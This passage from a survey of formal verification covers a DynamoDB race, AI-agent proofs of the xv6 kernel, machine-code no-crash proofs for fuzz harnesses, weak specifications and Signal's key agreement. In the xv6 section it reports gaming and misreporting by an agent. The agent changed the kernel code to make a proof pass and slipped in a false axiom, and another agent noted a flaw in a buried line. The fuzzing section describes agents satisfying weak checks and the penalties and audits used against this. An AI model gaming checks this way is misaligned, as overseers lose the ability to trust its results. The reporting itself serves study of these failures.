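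Once B has applied plan 145 everywhere, this invariant would guarantee that no address could go back to plan 100, so B could safely delete plan 100. But writing a plan preserves the invariant only if that plan is newer than the one in use at the moment of writing. A compared the plans much earlier, and nothing in the program establishes that the result is still true, so the proof fails at this step, much as the proof of Heartbleed's code fails at the missing length check. One repair is to compare and write in a single step that no other Enactor can interrupt.

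Amazon's engineers knew how to find such faults. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes a model they wrote of how DynamoDB copies data between machines. A program searched the model's possible states and found a bug that could lose data, which took at least 35 steps to trigger. The 2025 race needed far fewer steps, but it was in the automation that kept DynamoDB's address up to date, not in the copying of data.

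The two invariants would not have prevented all of that day's failures. AWS restored the directory by 2:25 a.m., but customers had trouble starting new virtual machines until the afternoon. Each physical server needs a "lease" from a management program before it can accept a new virtual machine, and many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. The management program now had so many to set up that attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries made the queue longer. Roughly, if it can handle c leases per minute and an attempt expires after T minutes, it can catch up only when no more than c × T are waiting. A proof that the system recovers would need the domain assumption that the queue stays within this limit, and someone would have to recheck that assumption whenever the number of servers grew. AWS said it would fix the race before turning the DNS automation back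 on, and it is building tests of the lease recovery process.

A cloud could reject every request without violating any of the access rules that Zelkova checks. During the outage, some customers could not sign in to their accounts because the sign-in service depended on DynamoDB.

### Software that serves AI models

AI data centers need the same kinds of isolation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, partly because AI agents themselves may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems that host them. It accepts that proof cannot remove every risk, but argues that securing only the parts people can define formally would still leave an agent far fewer ways to attack.

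One candidate is inference serving software, which runs users' questions through a model and returns the answers. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, a project to build such software with machine-checked proofs. Its partners include Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, and it receives funding from ARIA, a British government research agency. The project's main concerns are attacks that make the service unavailable and failures of isolation between customers whose questions share a graphics processor. A verified hypervisor does not prevent these isolation failures, because a single program inside one virtual machine may handle many customers' questions.

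In March 2023, ChatGPT had an isolation failure in software above the hypervisor. According to OpenAI, if a request was canceled at the wrong moment, its reply could remain on a shared connection and go to the next user. Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. To rule this out, a specification would have to require that every reply goes to the user who made the request, even when a request is canceled partway through.

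Software that serves AI models changes quickly, and each change can invalidate a proof. ARIA's funding call relies on AI to keep up, on the grounds that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI," since a checker examines the proofs. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* instead keeps the system small and fixed. Its design divides the data center into separate zones, connects them through verified protocols, and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Operators must accept limited connections to the outside, software that does not change, and tight restrictions on who can enter. RAND recommends such centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

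## The xv6 operating system, proved with AI agents

Before anyone used AI agents to verify a whole system, researchers tested language models on single theorems from the seL4 proof. The model received a theorem that people had already proved and wrote its own proof, which Isabelle checked. *Selene* (Zhang, Lu and Duan, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 340 of these theorems, with five attempts at each, and GPT-4 proved about 27%. It proved half of the theorems whose human proofs were one line long, but only one of the 59 in the hardest group, whose human proofs were seven to twenty lines long. The test excluded theorems with longer human proofs.

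In February 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that AutoReal, a small model they had trained on other seL4 proofs, proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%). The gap between 27% and 52% is a poor measure of progress because the test sets differ. AutoReal also had up to 256 attempts at each theorem; with five, it proved 37%. The researchers also gave it the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used.

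A month later, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports proving 77.6% of a third set of theorems. The program searched through possible next steps and dropped any that led to a statement with a counterexample. It proved mostly the easy theorems, and the human proofs of those theorems made up only 36% of the lines of proof in the test. It succeeded on about 20% of theorems with proofs longer than ten lines.

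In all three tests, people had already written the specification and broken the argument into thousands of small theorems. Agents have since taken on much of that work too. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich of MIT describe how they used AI agents to verify an entire operating-system kernel in 102 days, starting from only an idea.

The kernel is xv6, a small Unix-like system that students study and modify in lab assignments. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions. Unlike the microkernel seL4, xv6 runs its file system and disk driver in privileged mode, so the proof has to cover them as well. xv6 wasn't designed to be verified, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich only fixed bugs and made a few small changes. The proof is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq.

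### What the console may show

The main theorem concerns only what a person outside the machine can observe: when the power goes on and off, and which characters go in and out through the console. The command "echo" prints whatever follows it. If a user types "echo hello world," the only output the system can produce is "hello world" or one of a few error messages. Some other cases are:

| The user types | The console shows | Status |
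|---|---|---|
| echo foo | foo | allowed |
| echo foo | exec echo failed | allowed, since memory can run out |
| echo foo | bar | forbidden |
| seccomp xx | anything, until the next restart | unspecified |
| echo xx > /sh | anything, even after a restart | unspecified |

The last command writes the text "xx" over the shell, the program that reads the user's commands. After that, the theorem no longer covers the console, although the kernel's invariants still hold. The command "seccomp xx" runs an unverified program called xx in a sandbox. It could print a fake prompt, so nobody can trust the console until the machine restarts. The sandbox stops xx from changing files, except those already open when it started, and after a restart the theorem covers the console again.

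If h is the history of everything typed and printed, the theorem has the form

disciplined(h) implies legal(h)

where "disciplined" means that the user kept to the commands the theorem covers, and "legal" means that the output is among the allowed ones. The covered commands can print text, save it in files, search it and pass it from one program to another. If a user saves the word "again" in a file and restarts the machine, a search of the file must still find it.

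This short statement depends on a lot of code. Before "hello world" can appear, the kernel has to start a first program, which starts the shell, and the shell has to create a new process and load the echo program from the disk. A fault in any of these steps, or in echo itself, could put the wrong text on the screen. While the seL4 theorems describe what the kernel does when a program calls it, this one describes what a user sees, which is closer to what people want from a computer.

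### The machine in the proof

The xv6 proof needs none of seL4's assumptions about boot code, handwritten assembly and devices that write to memory. It is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't depend on the compiler, and it covers every instruction from power-on.

This requires a model of a whole computer. For the processor, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official description of RISC-V, written in a language called Sail. They ran eight copies of this description, one for each core, and added their own models of shared memory, two serial ports, an interrupt controller and a disk controller that reads and writes memory by itself. All of these can take steps in any order, even while a core is partway through an instruction, and the power can fail between any two steps.

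When xv6 changes a file, it first writes the new data to a log on the disk and then writes a header that lists what the log contains. After a crash, the kernel reads the header and carries out the listed changes. This works only if the header is never half old and half new. The disk model guarantees that a single sector is written completely or not at all, but xv6 writes the header as part of a two-sector block, and the power could fail between the two sectors. The proof shows that recovery reads only the first 124 bytes of the block. Those bytes are all in the first sector, so a crash leaves either the old header or the new one. This result still depends on the domain assumption that real disks write sectors whole.

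### Owning part of the machine

Eight cores and several devices can interleave their steps in far too many ways to examine one by one. Separation logic, which computer scientists developed for reasoning about memory, lets a proof ignore most of them. Its basic statement is

a ↦ v

This means that address a holds the value v and that the proof containing this statement owns a, so no other core or device may use it. The symbol ∗ means "and, separately." Since no proof can own the same address twice, "count ↦ 7 ∗ count ↦ 7" is always false.

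Suppose several cores share a counter, and each adds one to it like this:

```
acquire(lock)
count := count + 1
release(lock)
```

The middle line takes three instructions: load the number, add one, store the result. Without the lock, two cores could both load 7 and both store 8, and one increment would be lost. The lock is a place in memory that holds 0 when it is free and 1 when a core has taken it. Its invariant is

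∃v. lock ↦ v ∗ ((v = 0 ∗ ∃n. count ↦ n) ∨ v = 1)

In words, the invariant owns the counter while the lock is free, and does not own it while the lock is taken.

To acquire the lock, a core uses a special instruction that writes 1 into it and returns the old value in a single step. If the old value was 1, another core has the lock, so count ↦ n is not available to the proof and the core tries again. If the old value was 0, the invariant included count ↦ n. The lock now holds 1, so the invariant is true without count ↦ n, and the proof can remove it from the invariant and use it. No other core can access the counter until the lock is released, so the proof can treat the three instructions as if the machine had only one core. Before the core writes 0 back into the lock, the proof must return count ↦ n to the invariant, because otherwise the invariant would be false.

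The same idea rules out other common faults. For example, the function that frees a page of memory requires its caller to give up ownership of the page, so no verified code can use the page afterward. MachCSL, the framework that Kaashoek and Zeldovich built for the project, includes a general theorem that combines these local proofs into a single proof that covers every possible interleaving on the full machine.

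### Bugs in the kernel and in the model

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the text-search program grep. Several were found by tracking ownership in the proofs. For example, two parts of the kernel could write to the console's output buffer, one for programs' output and one for the kernel's own messages. Each part had a valid proof, but both proofs assumed ownership of the buffer, so they could not be combined in the final theorem. This conflict revealed a real bug. Each part checked that the buffer had room before writing to it, but if both checked at the same moment, they could overfill it.

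Some of the other bugs would have been hard to find by testing, because people had tested xv6 only on an emulator called QEMU. The kernel failed to clear old instructions from a RISC-V core's cache after loading a new program into memory, so the core could run instructions from an older program instead. This did not happen on QEMU in the authors' tests. QEMU also starts in a different mode from the one the RISC-V specification requires. On hardware that follows the specification, the kernel would have received signals that it had no code to handle.

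The official RISC-V model had a bug too. Each program has a page table, which maps its addresses to places in memory, and the processor marks an entry in this table when the program uses the corresponding page. In the model, a core did this by writing the whole entry back without checking whether it was still valid. If another core had just removed the entry to free the page, writing the old copy back would restore access to memory that might have been reassigned. The model's developers agreed that this was a mistake.

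The proof exposed this bug because the model allowed something that a processor should not do, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich could not prove the kernel safe on such a machine. The opposite error is more dangerous, because if a model leaves out something that real hardware does, the proof may succeed and nobody will notice. To look for errors of this kind, they wrote 77 tests and compared their model with QEMU, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor. They found 35 discrepancies. Their disk model always carried out requests in the order it received them, but QEMU's disk sometimes reordered them. Their early memory model also made every write visible to all cores at once, which QEMU did not. They corrected both models and repaired the proofs.

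Two of the remaining known discrepancies come from the official processor model. Each core has its own registers for certain interrupts, but the model allows access only to the first core's, which did not match the real board. The model also fixes the size and layout of the small cache in which a processor keeps recently used page-table entries. In one test, QEMU kept an entry that the model had discarded, so the theorem doesn't fully cover the emulator that xv6 is meant to run on.

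The last bug appeared when an agent moved the finished proof from Rocq to Lean. In a Sail description of a processor, "A and B" skips B if A is false. The program that translates Sail into Lean produced a version that always carried out B, so any changes B made to the machine happened even when A was false. A Lean proof could therefore have been valid for a processor that differs from the official one. Such a translation therefore belongs in the trusted base, where the Ethereum Foundation puts its own.

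### What the people did

The agents were sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with up to eight running at once. They wrote nearly 1.27 million lines of Rocq, and other tools generated the rest. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. Many were as simple as "finish the consoleintr proof." In the long ones, they mostly settled design questions. The prompts totaled about 160,000 words, three times the length of the paper. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the rented computers were an additional cost.

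Agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but bad at choosing the concepts in which to write one. They first described everything in the file system in terms of bytes on the disk. Every system call then needed a proof that, after a crash at any point, recovery would leave the right bytes. The specifications grew until the agents could no longer finish. The authors discarded this work and made the agents write specifications in terms of files and directories. The authors also told them to treat everything the log saves together as a single change, so that only the code for the log itself had to deal with crashes.

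Agents failed in similar ways on other parts of the kernel, adding lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal. Kaashoek and Zeldovich write that in each case they had not fully understood the problem, and that watching the agent fail helped them state it better. Three of the hardest parts took three attempts each. One agent spent two days revising its design for the disk cache. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then had two other agents criticize the design, and after about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the first agent finished the proof in two hours.

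The authors did not read the proofs, because Rocq checks every step. They also did not have to be very careful about the specifications of individual functions, because if one guarantees less than its caller needs, the two proofs won't fit together and Rocq will reject the final theorem. People still have to read the final theorem and the definitions it uses. For the console theorem, that is 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 lines of the official processor model.

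The function ialloc finds an unused file record on the disk and reserves it for a new file. An agent had to prove that no other process could be using that record, and couldn't. In one attempt, it changed xv6's code to make the proof work. The authors caught this because agents had no permission to change the official copy of xv6. In another attempt, it added the missing claim as an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The authors caught this because an automatic report lists every axiom behind the main theorem. The claim was false because of a bug in xv6. When a process deleted a file, the kernel marked its record as free slightly too early, and a new file could take the record while the first process was still using it. After the authors fixed the bug, the agents could prove the claim.

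In the other incident, Rocq had accepted a theorem that was supposed to show that the file system survives crashes. But the theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so a machine that lost all its files in a crash would have satisfied it. No proof checker can catch such a mistake, because the reasoning is valid. An agent had noted the problem in one line of a long document that the authors hadn't read in full. They learned of it only when they asked an agent to file away the notes of finished projects, and it replied that this project wasn't finished.

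### Limits, and a comparison with seL4

The theorem rules out wrong output but doesn't guarantee any output. A kernel that froze as soon as it started would satisfy it. xv6 did print output when run, but the proof doesn't show that every program keeps making progress. The theorem shows that the kernel is protected from programs, but it doesn't establish noninterference, which would mean that one program can't learn another's secrets.

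The theorem also assumes a memory model in which each core's writes take effect in the order the core made them. Suppose one core writes a message and then sets a flag to announce it. The model allows another core to read out of order, so that core may see the flag but an old message. RISC-V also permits chips that reorder the writes themselves, unless the program contains an instruction to prevent this, and the theorem does not apply to those chips.

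It is tempting to compare the 102 days with the years that seL4 took, but the two proofs cover different things:

| | seL4, first proof (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | about 8,700 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | about 200,000 lines | about 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | about 20 person-years | two people and their agents, 102 days |
| Processor cores | one | eight |
| Boot code and assembly | assumed correct | proved |
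| Devices that write to memory | assumed harmless | one disk controller, modeled |
| File system | not in the kernel | proved |
| Confidentiality | proved later | not proved |

Even if Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked full time, 102 days comes to about seven person-months. Some of the difference from seL4 has nothing to do with AI. The seL4 team had to work out how to verify a kernel at all, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich could start from an existing library for separation logic and an official processor model. They had also both verified file systems before. But xv6 was harder in some respects, since its cores share data and an interrupt can arrive in the middle of most kernel code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich believe that nobody would have written a proof this detailed by hand.

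The proof covers the kernel's exact bytes, so even a small edit to the source can move instructions and break proofs throughout the system. The researchers updated the kernel 26 times during the project. For the 25 updates with surviving records, the agents needed a median of 35 minutes and two prompts to repair the proofs. The slowest repair took about 12 hours, after an edit that changed what one function was supposed to do and moved most of the kernel's code.

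## Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Kaashoek and Zeldovich, both experts on operating systems, spent much of the xv6 project deciding what to prove. Most software has nobody to do this. The libraries that read images, fonts and XML files on phones and in browsers have documentation, but no exact statement of what they must do. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, presented a way around this problem that relies on the libraries' existing tests. Anthropic lists Zeldovich as a co-author of the work.

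The tests are fuzz harnesses. A fuzz harness is a small program that feeds generated inputs to a library in order to make it crash, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs thousands of them around the clock for open-source projects. A harness for an XML library might look like this:

```
test(data, size):
    parser := new_parser()
    parse(parser, data, size)
    free(parser)
```

A fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different bytes and reports any that crash it. It can try billions of inputs, but a 64-megabyte file has 2^512,000,000 possible contents. Anthropic and Theorem kept the harness and replaced the fuzzer with a proof that no input makes the function crash.

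### From a test to a theorem

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a critical reply from the National University of Singapore, explains that the pipeline first compiles the harness and the library into a single program for RISC-V processors. For C and C++ code, the compiler adds checks that stop the program if it accesses memory it should not or does something the language leaves undefined. Without these checks, a program can read past the end of a buffer and carry on, as servers did with Heartbleed. The checks turn such a read into a crash, so a proof that the program never crashes also covers memory safety.

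The pipeline then combines the compiled program with mathematical models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, every run of the program on x ends normally

The same input can lead to different runs, because Linux may place the program's data at different addresses or refuse its requests for more memory. The theorem covers every response that the model of Linux allows. It also guarantees that the parser terminates, whereas the xv6 theorem would hold even for a kernel that froze immediately.

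Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand. The company Theorem had used the same idea in *lf-lean*, a project in which AI models translated code from Rocq to Lean. For each piece of source code, a program generated the theorem that any valid translation had to satisfy. People can check such a generator once and then use it on as many programs as they like.

Claude writes the proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it. If Claude finds an input that crashes the program, it patches the library, the pipeline generates a new theorem for the patched version, and Claude tries to prove it. AI agents may satisfy a weak check without doing the task; for example, the easiest way to stop a parser from crashing is to make it reject every file. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited a log of all patches.

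The work took a few weeks and covered 239 harnesses from 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), about 900 times the length of the first seL4 proof. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), one proof runs to about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

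Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML library, now listed as CVE-2026-56132. Other bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to reach. For example, suppose a program reserves 100 bytes of memory for each byte of input and calculates the total as a 32-bit number, which wraps around to zero at about 4.295 billion. An input of 43 million bytes needs 4.3 billion bytes, but the program would reserve only about 5 million and then write past the end. A proof for all inputs under 64 megabytes has to handle this case. Covering larger inputs would require raising the limit, generating the theorem again and repeating the proof.

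### The scope of the guarantee

Each theorem is about one single-threaded program that has a fixed amount of memory and contains all the library code it uses. The theorems don't rule out a crash when two threads share a parser and one frees memory that the other is still reading. The model also excludes faulty hardware and programs that load their libraries while running. The trusted base consists of the harness, the theorem statement, the models of RISC-V and Linux, the Rocq checker, and the computer the checker runs on.

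Most phones and laptops have Arm or x86 processors, so their copies of libexpat are different files from the one in the proof and were built with compilers the proof does not cover. The proof is still good evidence, though not a guarantee for these machines, that the source code has no memory errors on the paths the harness takes. Where Claude patched a library, the theorem holds for the patched version, so users benefit only once they install the patch.

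Anthropic has released only some of the material. EconoTimes reports that the release includes proofs for programs that needed no changes and theorem statements for programs that Claude could not prove. Lim and colleagues found public proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries, so outsiders can rerun the checker only on those.

A proof that a harness never crashes can establish more than memory safety, because many harnesses contain tests of their own. For example, the harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress the result and crash deliberately if it differs from the original. The theorem then implies, for every input x under 64 megabytes,

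decompress(compress(x)) = x

This guarantee is useful, but a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe the compressed format. OpenNET reports that Claude also produced a proof of this more demanding kind, showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib compression conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for the format.

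Python has no such formal standard. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the language and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the usual interpreter, behaves. To compare the new interpreter with CPython, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both. The results agreed for 99.95% of them, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases. AWS had tested its authorization engine in much the same way and for the same reason.

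Many security faults never cause a crash. A library that accepted every digital signature as genuine would run smoothly, and Claude could prove that its harness never crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

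### When a program calls the library differently

Lim and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even to memory safety. A fuzz harness usually calls a few of a library's functions, once each and in a fixed order, so the theorem does not cover programs that call them differently.

The paper's example is a small invented library that reads data in pieces. A program opens a stream, reads from it any number of times, and closes it. The stream has a capacity, cap, which is the length of its data, and a position, pos, where the next read starts.

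```
read(stream, buf, len):
    if pos ≥ cap: return 0
    if len > cap: len := cap
    copy len bytes from data[pos] onward into buf
    pos := pos + len
```

The third line limits len to cap, the length of the whole stream, when it should limit it to cap − pos, the number of bytes that remain. The fuzz harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read pos is 0, so cap − pos equals cap and the faulty line gives the right answer. Claude could prove that this harness never crashes on inputs under 64 megabytes.

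Suppose another program reads 40 bytes at a time from a stream of 64 bytes. The first read is fine and moves pos to 40. On the second read, len is 40, which is less than 64, so the check passes. The function then copies bytes 40 to 79, the last 16 of which lie outside the buffer. This is the same kind of fault as Heartbleed, and it occurs even though the program uses the function correctly.

A harness that called the functions in random order would not solve the problem. It would soon read from a stream it had already closed, and the program would crash even if the library's code were correct. The theorem would therefore be false for every library of this kind.

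Lim and colleagues propose "verification harnesses," which make every legal sequence of calls and no illegal ones. They call the rules that separate legal sequences from illegal ones an environment specification, because these rules describe the programs around the library. The new harness treats its input as a list of instructions. Each pair of bytes selects an operation (open, read or close) and gives it a number, such as how many bytes to read. If the operation would be illegal at that point, the harness skips it or closes the old stream first. An input of 70 bytes exposes the fault above: two bytes to open a stream, 64 bytes of data, and two bytes for each of the two reads. Because the theorem covers every input, it now covers every legal program that keeps one stream open at a time, and the fault makes it false for this library.

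Some of the rules concern the order of calls. Lim and colleagues write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. One of them is

G(close → X(¬read W open))

G means "always," X means "from the next call on," and W means "until, if ever." So after any close, no read may occur until the next open. Other rules concern the values a program passes. For example, the length given to a read must not exceed the size of the receiving buffer. The harness does not restrict the data in the stream itself, because the library is supposed to handle malformed data.

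AI agents write these harnesses. One agent works out the rules from the library's code and documentation, a second writes the harness, and a third writes the temporal formulas. A final step checks that the harness and the formulas agree. The researchers then reviewed each harness against the documentation and did not have to rewrite any.

They built harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries with public proofs. One of the other three was an application with no functions for other programs to call. The remaining two, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, each have more than 2,000 public functions, and Lim and colleagues thought that nobody could properly review a harness for so many. For each of the 29, they counted what share of the library's public functions appears in the harness:

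| Library | Purpose | Fuzz harness | Verification harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| cJSON | reading and writing JSON data | 6.5% | 100% |
| zlib | compression | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| libpcap | capturing network traffic | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| Varnish | storing copies of web pages | 0.7% | 71.7% |
| Average of all 29 | | 22.1% | 89.3% |

The average of 22.1% probably understates how much code the existing proofs cover. It counts only functions named in the harness, and a single call to a function like "parse" can run most of a parser. But it doesn't account for the order of calls or the values passed in them. In the invented library, the fuzz harness calls all three functions and would score 100%, but it misses the fault.

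So far nobody has proved any of the new harnesses, and the proofs will be harder than those for fuzz harnesses. A fuzz harness makes a fixed sequence of calls, each starting from a known state. A verification harness can make any number of calls, so the proof needs an invariant that holds after every one of them. For the stream library, part of the invariant is pos ≤ cap. With the right limit, a read copies at most cap − pos bytes, so pos cannot pass cap. With the faulty limit, the second read moves pos from 40 to 80 while cap is 64, and the proof fails at that step. In a real library, the invariant has to describe linked structures in memory and which part of the program owns each buffer, all in terms of machine code. Lim and colleagues published the 29 harnesses as challenges for others to prove, and have already found new bugs by running ordinary fuzzing with them.

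Volunteers verifying Rust's standard library also found that writing specifications by hand was too slow. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, the number of handwritten contracts stopped growing around October 2025, when they covered only a small fraction of the library. AWS engineers then built Autoharness, a tool that generates a harness for every eligible function. Each harness calls its function with inputs that stand for all possible values, so it covers more than a fuzz harness that always passes the same length. However, if a function has an unwritten precondition, the tool may report failures on inputs that no caller is allowed to send.

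### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

Specifications other than fuzz harnesses also miss faults. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project at secunet, a German security company, in which AI agents wrote encryption and networking software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. The verification tool broke the work into 49,280 statements and proved all of them, but the software still had faults.

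One was in FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand quantum computers. The standard defines several versions of different strengths. One step packs a message into a list of numbers, and the agent's code always put two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version. For this module, the tool had proved only that the code never fails while running, for example through an overflow or an access outside an array. Packing the wrong number of bits causes no such failure. The smallest version passed the official test cases, and the fault appeared only when the agents ran the test cases for the larger versions.

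The other fault was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both sides calculate their encryption keys by hashing four values joined in a fixed order:

key = hash(K, H, X, session)

K is a secret that the two sides have just agreed on, H is a summary of their exchange so far, X is a letter that distinguishes one key from another, and "session" identifies the connection. The agent's code put X before H. The program still completed the opening exchange with OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation, because that exchange does not use these keys. The first encrypted message then failed. Testing the program against a copy of itself would not have revealed the fault, because both copies would have calculated the same wrong key. No statement in the proof specified what the key should be.

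If a person had written the right formula into the specification, the tool would have rejected the agent's code. But that person would have had to copy the formula correctly from the standard, and a proof cannot show that a specification matches a standard written in English. Philipp therefore relies on several kinds of check, including official test cases, tests against other people's software, and human review of specifications.

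### Measuring how much a specification requires

Computers can help find specifications that require too little. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. The copying contract that a zero-filling function could satisfy was weak in this sense.

Their tool works on programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers write preconditions and postconditions and an SMT solver checks the code against them. To show that a specification is weak, the tool makes small changes to the program until it finds a version that still passes verification but gives a different output on some input. One program in their data calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its postcondition requires only that the answer is not negative. For a ladder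 with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the right answer is 462. The tool replaced the whole program with one that always returns 0, and Dafny accepted it.

To show that a specification is strong, the tool asks Dafny to prove that two outputs for the same input must be equal. If Q(x, y) means that the postcondition accepts output y for input x, the statement is

Q(x, y) and Q(x, y′) implies y = y′

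for every valid x. Dafny may use only the specification here and not the program's code, so the proof succeeds only if the specification itself determines the output. Noninterference has a similar definition.

Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 verified programs from two collections that researchers use to test AI systems. They found 3,323 of the specifications, or 85%, to be weak. These programs are short exercises rather than production software, so the figure is little evidence of how common weak specifications are in practice. The labeling errors are more informative. People and language models had already labeled the specifications as strong or weak, and 16.3% of the labels were wrong. In the smaller collection, which people had labeled by hand, 19 of the 20 mistakes were weak specifications labeled strong.

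Weak specifications have also turned up in serious research systems. IronFleet, a verified system written in Dafny, keeps copies of data consistent on several computers. Its code carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. Other researchers switched off the part that discards duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. If such a system handled payments, it could charge a customer twice for a duplicated request.

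A strong specification can still be wrong. "Put two bits into each number" is a strong specification for the FrodoKEM code, but it is wrong for the larger versions. A weak specification may also be deliberate, like the freedom that seL4's original specification gave the scheduler. A tool can detect that a specification leaves something open, but a person has to decide whether it should.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the shift Kleppmann predicted has happened, and that the main difficulty now lies in specifications, models and assumptions. They discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny used a couple of short prompts to have Claude describe a software toolkit formally in Lean, and got 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a good way to find bugs, but it does not show whether the code is correct.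 They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But Lim and colleagues, whose background is in fuzzing, reached the same conclusion, and the faults in Philipp's software support it. Proving is not yet easy, though. Claude failed to prove some of the OSS-Fuzz harnesses, and the more general harnesses from Singapore have not yet been proved.

### Cost, and proofs for common processors

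Philipp gives figures for the time and money a small team needs for AI-written proofs. FrodoKEM, another key-agreement method called ML-KEM, and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in fees for the AI models. The supervisor chose between the agents' proposals and reviewed the results, but wrote no code or proofs. A junior programmer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable version of FrodoKEM, while the agents' version took about six hours of supervision. That is a 40-fold reduction in human time, or about 20-fold after including review and preparing instructions for the agents. The estimate rests on this single comparison, and it is for proofs that the code does not fail while running, which are much easier than proofs of functional correctness.

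The machine-code proofs for OSS-Fuzz need far more computing. Lim and colleagues list the number of tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for, among the things that must come down before verification can become as routine as fuzzing. Some of the work is repeated. If ten programs contain the same compression library, Claude may have to prove the same facts about it ten times. A way to reuse proofs would eliminate much of this repeated work.

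Two other companies, Zellic and V12, are verifying programs for x86, the type of processor that most computers have. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. The companies believe it is the first published proof to cover such a program end to end. The program includes code from glibc, the C library that most Linux software uses. Like Anthropic and Theorem, Zellic and V12 work on machine code, so they can treat programs written in any language the same way. The x86 instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V, partly because its instructions vary in length from 1 to 15 bytes. The companies are therefore using AI models with expert guidance to build a framework they can reuse for other x86 programs.

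Google DeepMind has a similar system called AlphaProof Code. TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026) describes how the system generates proofs about compiled machine code, including that of security libraries.

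## The encryption code of the Signal messenger

Users of a messaging app need to know that nobody else can read or forge their messages, including someone who controls the network, runs the server and has stolen some of the keys. A proof that the app never crashes would be of little use to them, because an app that sent every message unencrypted might never crash either. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced proofs of this kind of security for libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes them as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees with the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. WhatsApp, Google Messages and Facebook Messenger use versions of the same protocol.

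### Agreeing on a key, and changing it

Two phones that have never been in contact need a shared secret key, but everything they send each other passes through a server that may be hostile. The classic solution is the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Both phones use a public number g and a public prime p, and they keep only the remainder of each result after dividing by p. Alice's phone picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, and Bob's picks b and sends gᵇ. Each phone then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number, and both get gᵃᵇ. With g = 5, p = 23, a = 4 and b = 3, Alice sends 4, Bob sends 10, and both get 18. An eavesdropper can crack numbers this small by trying them all. Signal uses points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders, with numbers so large that nobody knows how to find the shared value on an ordinary computer in a realistic time.

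Bob's phone may be switched off when Alice first writes to him, so it uploads a set of public keys to Signal's server in advance. Said and Morio (2026), in *From Specs to Apps*, describe the set. It has a long-term identity key, several shorter-lived "prekeys," and prekeys of a newer type that should resist quantum computers. Alice's phone downloads these, makes a fresh key pair of its own, and performs several Diffie–Hellman exchanges at once. Slightly simplified, both phones compute

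root = hash(DH(Iₐ, P_b), DH(Fₐ, I_b), DH(Fₐ, P_b), q)

Iₐ and I_b are the two identity keys, P_b is Bob's prekey and Fₐ is Alice's fresh key. The last input, q, is a random secret that Alice's phone encrypts with Bob's quantum-resistant key. It is meant to prevent someone who records the conversation today from decrypting it with a quantum computer in twenty years. Signal calls this handshake PQXDH.

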